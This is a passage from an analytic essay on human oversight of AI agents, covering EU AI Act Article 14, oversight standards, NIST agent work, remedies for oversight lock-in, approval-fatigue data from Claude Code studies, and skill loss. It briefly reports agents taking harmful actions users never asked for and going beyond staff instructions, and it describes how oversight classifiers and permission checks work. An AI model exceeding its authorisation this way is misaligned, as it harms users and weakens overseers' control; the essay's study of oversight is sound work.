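| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Notice that it is rejecting far more nurses than usual | No |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Question a ranking that looks convincing | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means | No |
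| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Put a rejected applicant back on the list | Only if the output has no effect until someone uses it |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Halt the agent before it sends more rejections | Only actions it has not yet taken |

The hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, as the German engineering association VDE notes in its list of deployers' duties.

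None of this requires a person to approve each action. The agent could send rejections immediately and still comply with Article 14 if the overseer could monitor it, stop it and reverse its decisions, and if those measures suited the risk. A more dangerous system might need approval in advance, but Article 14 leaves that initial judgement to the provider. EU data-protection law separately restricts important decisions about people that software makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

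### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human decision in one field, the use of remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If a stadium camera matched a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, guards could not turn the visitor away on that basis until two such people had verified the match. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

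EU or national law may also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person check where it considers the check disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the main users of this technology, so the exception could remove much of the demand for human review that the rule would otherwise guarantee. Vendors will still have to offer the remaining users a design that holds matches until people have checked them.

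### A postponed start

Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). Danish Standards explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

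Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A firm could therefore adopt a low-oversight agent in 2027 and keep it, which favours agents already in use. Vendors change agents often, so the exemption may not last long. But regulators will have to decide which updates are significant.

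### Standards for human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react or how to test for excessive reliance on a system. European standards will supply these details. Once the EU publishes a reference to one of these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply in another way but then has to show that its method works.

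The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC published it in July 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its Official Journal reference on 19 October. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, released it on 7 August for comment until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guide to Article 14.

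The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval in advance appears instead in a separate part on biometric identification, under "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If the final standard keeps this structure, vendors of most high-risk systems will have a clear guide to building alerts and monitoring screens, but perhaps not an approval step.

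ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), known as DIS 42105. The draft is for all types of organisations, and its public consultation in Germany ended in February 2026. As its title indicates, it provides guidance and does not impose requirements, but a government or a customer could still refer to it in a contract.

### Keeping a system open to review

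Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a system for as long as it is in use, not only when it is released. A vendor could not, for example, get approval for a recruitment agent with a stop button and then remove the button in an update.

Article 14 does not require a firm to remain able to work with human approval. Suppose the hospital had a trained overseer and a working stop button, and wanted to approve each choice. It could still lose applicants if recruitment agencies withdrew anyone it did not accept within ten minutes, and Article 14 does not oblige the agencies to wait. The article keeps the controls on the agent available, but in the carton purchase the hardest things to change were the supplier's prices, stock and deadlines.

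Regulators may also struggle to tell whether oversight still works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists, which may miss the purpose of Article 14, with tests of people using the system, which cost more. It is also unclear how often such tests would need repeating. A hospital might pass in its first year but fail in its fifth, after overseers who had screened applicants by hand were replaced by people who never had.

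### American work on agent standards

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Its main work on standards for agents takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began in February 2026, has three parts, none of which requires human review: supporting industry standards, encouraging open protocols, and researching security and how agents prove their identity.

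The identity work could still make review easier to restore. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) consider how to manage agents ranging from those whose actions need human approval to those that act fully autonomously. They ask how to link an agent's identity to that of the person who authorises it, and how to keep records that nobody can later deny. A supplier could use such a link to check that an agent placing an order had a named person's approval. Most of this technology would produce shared returns, because unreviewed agents need reliable identities too.

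The project would begin with agents inside a single enterprise. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first results may help little when a buyer's agent deals with a supplier's agent.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about the concept paper, also warns that people who have to confirm too many requests develop the fatigue Ou describes. It compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests until the victim accepts one. The post adds that there may be no standards for this problem yet. One way it mentions to reduce the number of requests is an approved "flight plan", a set of actions that a person agrees to in advance. A flight plan is human review if the person sees the specific actions before they take effect. If it only sets limits within which the agent makes its own choices, it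 resembles the autonomous payment mode described earlier.

In October, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. gHale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that these are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, not for firms that buy such agents.

Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work may influence procurement requirements and the actions of financial supervisors. An American bank might then have to follow NIST's guidance on agents even if Congress had passed no law on the subject.

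### A compulsory pause function

Legislators who wanted to go further than Article 14 could require every agent that takes consequential actions to have a working way to hold those actions until a person decides. The software would be inexpensive, since approval layers already exist and current protocols let requests wait. Keeping the function usable would cost more. A law might require firms to run on human approval for one day each quarter, much as offices hold fire drills. The manufacturer places about 100 orders a day, so at ten minutes each its staff would spend about 17 hours on each drill, or 67 hours a year, compared with 6,000 hours to review every order all year.

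The main objection is that suppliers' quotes would still expire while an agent was paused, so the manufacturer might have a pause function that it could not practically use. Drills would at least reveal this early, when few suppliers depend on instant acceptance. They would also show which staff could no longer judge an order. Some systems would need an exemption because pausing them is dangerous, as with a driverless car about to brake.

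### A common date

A government could instead set a date on which all firms in a market must restore review, so that no firm has to go first. This is the most expensive of the three remedies because every firm, including those whose orders carry little risk, must pay for staff, software and new contracts at once. In the earlier example, the ten firms' joint move cost more than it brought in, so a compulsory date would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough harm to outsiders.

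The main objection is that firms may not believe the deadline. The EU postponed its deadline for stand-alone systems by 16 months, less than a week before it was due. If the payoffs in the 200-firm illustration are annual, an assurance-first firm that restored review on the original date while all the others waited for the new one would lose 16 in payoff and need two years of the joint gain to recover it. After one postponement, firms have reason to wait until the last moment before the next deadline, and if most are unprepared, another postponement becomes more likely.

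A government can make a common date more credible by settling the technical standards first and starting with a small group of firms that trade mainly with each other. Arthur's result on timing is still a reason not to rely on a common date alone, because the evidence needed to justify the expense may come late.

### Public purchasing

Governments can also create demand for human review by requiring it in the systems they buy. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to choose systems with features such as pausing and manual override, and to write their oversight requirements into design or procurement documents. A public hospital could go further and refuse to buy any agent that cannot hold orders until a person approves them.

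A public hospital could also require its suppliers to keep quotes open for two hours. Purchasing rules have an advantage over a pause function because they let the public buyer change the deadlines as well as the software. A supplier that has adapted its pricing and stock systems for the hospital can offer the same terms to private customers at little extra cost.

Taxpayers would pay for this. If longer quotes added 1% to prices, as in the carton example, a public body that spent 100 million dollars a year through agents would pay an extra million, plus the wages of its approvers. The main objection is that public demand may be too small or too separate to affect the rest of the market. Public authorities in the EU spend about 14% of GDP on goods, services and works. If they made up 14% of the users in the 200-firm illustration and all used reviewed agents, the first private firm to restore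 review would still lose 6.4. Vendors might also sell governments a special edition with approval steps and stop developing those steps in their ordinary products. Requiring public bodies to buy only products that are also on general sale would reduce this risk but leave them with less choice.

The three remedies work best at different times. A pause function with regular drills is worth requiring early for actions that could do serious harm, because it costs little and lets firms check whether they could still return to human review. Meanwhile, public buyers can keep offering longer deadlines. A common date for restoring review makes sense only once there is good evidence that firms cannot restore it separately, and that either they would be better off with it or outsiders need it.

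### Freezing a poor form of review into law

Any of these rules could make firms keep a bad method of review. If a law required a person to approve every tool request, not just the final order, the manufacturer's staff would probably start approving requests without reading them. Vendors would still design their products around the rule, and firms that had paid to comply might oppose changing it. The rule would then be locked in, much as American vehicle standards still required a brake pedal when driverless cars arrived.

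Rushing the standards increases the danger. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that lets the standards bodies publish an AI standard without a final vote if the draft gets a positive result in its public enquiry, and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, providers may build products around faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Outsiders may also struggle to see who shaped the text. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in how these standards are written.

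A law is less likely to lock in a poor method if it specifies the required result instead. For example, it could require that a competent person be able to stop a harmful order before it takes effect, and let firms choose how, whether with spending thresholds, a second AI model that flags doubtful orders, or something not yet invented. Article 14 already takes this approach for most systems. Compliance with such a law is harder to check, however. An inspector can check for an approval button in minutes, but to find out whether people can stop harmful orders, the inspector would have to plant some and count how many are caught.

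## Data from agents in use and the people who review them

Most of the data on human review in practice comes from software development, where people have used AI agents longest and most heavily. Anthropic collected much of it. The company sells the coding agent Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent run longer without stopping, so its figures need some caution. These figures cover how often people approve an agent's actions, how much output is waiting for their review and how many mistakes they catch. Researchers know less about whether people who stop reviewing lose the ability to do it.

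### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

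Anthropic concludes that experienced users now oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is monitoring rather than human review. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic's own model classed 32% as supplying missing context or corrections and 17% as a response to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive.

Experience may not be the whole explanation. People who dislike unattended agents may have stopped using the product before their 750th session. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so anyone who wanted the agent to work alone first had to learn how to change the setting.

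These users are not locked in. They can turn approval back on with a keyboard shortcut, and nothing in the data suggests that they want to but can't. A falling rate of review is evidence of lock-in only if firms want review back and cannot restore it. Review may also decline because agents improve. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

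To look beyond its own coding product, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool requests from agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). But Anthropic's model classified the requests, and the company could not see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

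The average is also a poor guide to purchasing, since almost half the requests came from software engineering and no other field made up more than a few percent. One in 15 tool requests in the manufacturer's purchasing (6.7%) commits the firm, about eight times the share of irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample.

### More output than people can read

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees devoted to "meta-work", or managing other agents, rose from 10% to 22%.

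Only part of that 22% is checking. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary on the study, lists examples of meta-work such as writing instructions for groups of agents, building an agent to sort other agents' requests, and having one agent review another's output. In the last example, an agent replaces a human reviewer. The 22% is a share of sessions, so it does not show how much of the working week employees spend on meta-work.

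The study estimates how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results:

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer would need about 425 hours to read a week of this output, and a week has only 168. Human review can skip much of what an agent writes, because much of it is intermediate work that never takes effect. If only one word in 50 described a consequential action, an engineer could read those words in about eight and a half hours a week. Whether review remains practical depends on how well a firm can identify the text that describes consequential actions.

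The agents at Anthropic are not good at helping people tell urgent matters from trivial ones. One engineer complained that they raise both with the same level of concern.

If agents wait for 80% of a session, removing every wait would let them finish in a fifth of the time. Dropping review would remove only part of the waiting, because some of it is for new instructions. An idle agent also costs a firm much less than an idle employee, and Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic is also an unusual workplace. One employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

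Other companies' reviewers also have more to do. Developers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are merged into the code. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in 2025 on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the time spent in review rose by 91%. These teams may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the number of code changes that engineers at Anthropic saved rose fivefold in six months.

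A queue for code review locks a firm into unreviewed agents less than a supplier's deadline does, because finished code can wait a few days and still be usable. The delay may be enough to make the firm cut back on review, but it can reverse that decision without asking its trading partners.

StrongDM, a security software company, reported in February 2026 that a team of three had worked since July 2025 under rules that forbid people to write or review code. The team writes specifications, and agents produce the software. The team then tests the software against realistic user scenarios, which it keeps separate from the code, and against simulated copies of services such as Slack.

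This is StrongDM's own account of a method it is proud of, and it does not establish whether the software has fewer faults than reviewed code would. The team could start reading its code tomorrow, whatever other firms do, but the first reviews would be slow because nobody on the team has been reading the code and so nobody would know it.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree when a decision is large enough to think about.

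Anthropic tested their attention by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that replaces the user in auto mode. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals allow a full comparison:

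| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The human testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the fatigue that Ou describes, also called approval fatigue. Testers who got through that many requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

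The experiment is a vendor's test of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and software is good at finding errors of that kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for. Employees had refused some of the 52, so human review worked in those cases. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

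But few users are that careful. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of them had rules broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For many firms, the realistic choice is between a good automated check and a person who clicks "approve" without reading.

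Data from real sessions shows the same pattern, but is less reliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A firm that replaces inattentive human approval with a better automated check has no reason to switch back. Under the tests for harmful lock-in, it is not locked in at a loss, however strong the pressure to keep its agents running. Lock-in is harmful only if the alternative is human review that people would actually do well.

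This argument is weaker for purchasing than for code. If an agent orders a grade of carton that collapses in a damp warehouse, the order isn't destructive and doesn't exceed what the user authorised, so a classifier like Claude Code's would probably allow it. A person or program reviewing the order would need to know about cardboard to catch the mistake.

Review can also be better organised than it was in the experiment. A buyer who reviewed all 3,000 of the manufacturer's orders would see about 140 each working day, which is well into the range where the testers had nearly stopped noticing. A spending threshold that selected 300 orders would leave about 14 a day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they don't. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay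 the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use it to judge performance.

### Restoring checks automatically

Firms have already restored some checks quickly. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were tired of approving requests and were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. Since mid-May 2026, auto mode's classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Garner Health, a health-care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through a central setting. Both examples come from Anthropic's announcement of its own product, but the changes are simple enough to believe.

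Neither company needed its suppliers or customers to change anything. This is further evidence against lock-in within a firm, although the checking they restored was automated. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, agents work in auto mode, but engineers still review the finished pull requests.

Automated checks still depend on people for difficult cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The reviewer has to understand a situation that the software could not resolve, perhaps after weeks without reviewing anything. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because automation leaves people with the hardest cases but gives them little practice in handling them.

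Outsiders cannot yet tell how well such mixed systems work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish a measure of how well they oversee their own agents and can intervene in what the agents do. Anthropic has released its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor the figures, which would help with the conflict of interest in reporting on itself.

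### How reviewing could weaken reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor human review can reinforce itself. An agent asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the task and become worse at spotting errors. AI companies may then train their models on users' approvals, and the models could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review still harder.

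If this is right, a firm that wants to restore review may find that its former reviewers can no longer do it well. But a firm that had kept review would also lose skill, because an approver who clicks through 140 orders a day is not practising purchasing either. The loss of skill therefore favours low-oversight agents over reviewed ones only if approvers keep more of their skill than people who have stopped reviewing. To maintain their skills, firms may need people to do some of the work themselves, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If each of the manufacturer's three approvers bought without an agent for one day a month, this would take 36 working days a year in total.

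Medicine provides some evidence of skill loss. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

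This is a fall of about a fifth within months in an important skill. The study was not a controlled experiment, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The AI only marked possible polyps on a screen, and a doctor still examined every patient. If the AI caused the decline, doctors lost skill even though they were reviewing its work.

In a randomised experiment on learning, Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, this group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the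 assistant for explanations learned more than those who only had it write the code.

Reviewers have to find errors, so the result supports the concern that people who learn with AI will be weaker reviewers. But the programmers took the quiz right after a short task, and they used a chat assistant, not an agent. Anthropic also conducted the research, though the finding is unfavorable to its product.

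Neither study measured how well people review an agent's work or how quickly they regain a skill once they start practising again. The speed of recovery matters more for lock-in. If the doctors could recover their skill in a month of unaided examinations, skill loss would make restoring review only slightly harder. If recovery took years, skill loss might be the largest obstacle to restoring review.

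Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that judging a document is much easier than following an agent through a long plan, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This explains why review is difficult, but not why people's skills would keep declining. Engineers at Nuro and Adobe, who review complete pieces of work, may have found one way to adapt.

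### Where new reviewers would come from

A firm whose reviewers have lost their skills can hire others if someone has trained them. Experienced buyers and programmers usually learned by first doing the simple work that agents now do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of junior employees in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%. Their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones.

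There are signs of the same change in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for which researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Interviews with Anthropic's customers cannot show how common this is, and companies also hire less for reasons unrelated to AI.

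A shortage of this kind would take time to appear. Suppose it takes five years of ordinary purchasing work to become a good approver. If firms stop hiring trainees today, they will have as many newly qualified approvers as usual for the next five years and then none. If a firm decides in the sixth year to restore review, the trainees it hires then won't be ready until the eleventh. It can compete for the approvers who remain, but if many firms restore review at the same time, they will bid up those approvers' wages.

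The shortage could therefore make one firm's difficulty a problem for all of them. A firm that pays to train a buyer may lose that buyer to a competitor. As long as many firms train people, each can find experienced staff. Once most have stopped, a firm that wants to keep human review has to train its own staff, which makes reviewed agents more expensive relative to unreviewed ones. This would be the kind of self-reinforcing mechanism that lock-in requires.

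Hiring could also correct itself. Anthropic's managers now look more for autonomy and judgement and less for technical expertise, according to Wilmers and colleagues. If firms pay more for people who can judge an agent's work, more people will try to learn that skill, but they may lack a junior job in which to learn it.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a whole community might stop learning. It assumes that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge, each of which makes the other more valuable. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how different grades of cardboard cope with damp. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as where a particular customer will store the cartons.

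People who work out a decision for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge that others use later. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make. An AI agent that gives good advice about their case takes away much of their reason to make the effort. They make better decisions today, but the community's general knowledge stops growing and gradually goes out of date.

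A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can become a trap. Let *K* be the stock of general knowledge, from 0 to 1, and *a* the accuracy of the AI's advice on the same scale. Someone who has studied their own case makes a decision worth 10*K*, but the study costs them 3. Someone who relies on the AI makes a decision worth 10*Ka* and pays nothing. People therefore study only if

10*K*(1 − *a*) ≥ 3.

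If everyone studies, *K* rises towards 1. If nobody does, it falls by 10% a year.

| Accuracy of the AI (*a*) | General knowledge needed for people to keep studying |
|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 (impossible) |

Suppose *K* is 1 and *a* is 0.5. Everyone studies and gets 10 − 3 = 7. A new model then raises *a* to 0.8. Relying on it is worth 8, so everyone stops studying and is better off. The next year the same advice is worth only 7.2, because people understand less of what it depends on. The year after, it is worth about 6.5, which is less than the 7 they got before the new model.

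At this point, people would start studying again if a regulator limited the AI's accuracy to 0.5, since *K* is still above 0.6. After five years without study, *K* has fallen to 0.59 and the same limit would no longer get people to study. After 12 years it is 0.28, and people would not study even if the AI disappeared. In Arthur's model, a technology becomes hard to leave because others have adopted it, whereas here people find it hard to return to their own judgement because others have stopped contributing to the knowledge that judgement relies on.

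The full model has the same pattern. When people's effort responds strongly to incentives, a community may end up with either a high level of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI advice widens the range of starting points from which general knowledge collapses. Above a certain accuracy, it collapses from any starting point. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that people are generally best off when the AI's advice has intermediate accuracy.

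Nobody has measured where these thresholds lie, or shown that any profession is near one. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, declined as people turned to AI. That fits the first step of the argument, but it does not show that programmers as a group know less, since they may now learn the same things elsewhere.

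Some of the model's assumptions probably exaggerate the danger for firms. Its people are short-lived and have no long career to prepare for, while a manufacturer that employs a buyer for 20 years has a reason to invest in what the buyer learns. AI systems may also produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this, some knowledge survives the collapse, but the other results hold as long as AI cannot fully replace what people contribute.

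One remedy in the model is to make the AI's advice less precise, so that people still have a reason to learn, but this is hard to defend to a patient who would have received better advice. The other is to share what people learn more widely, which always helps in the model. If ten manufacturers pooled the serious errors they found by checking random samples of orders, each might be able to train its approvers on 360 errors a year instead of 36.
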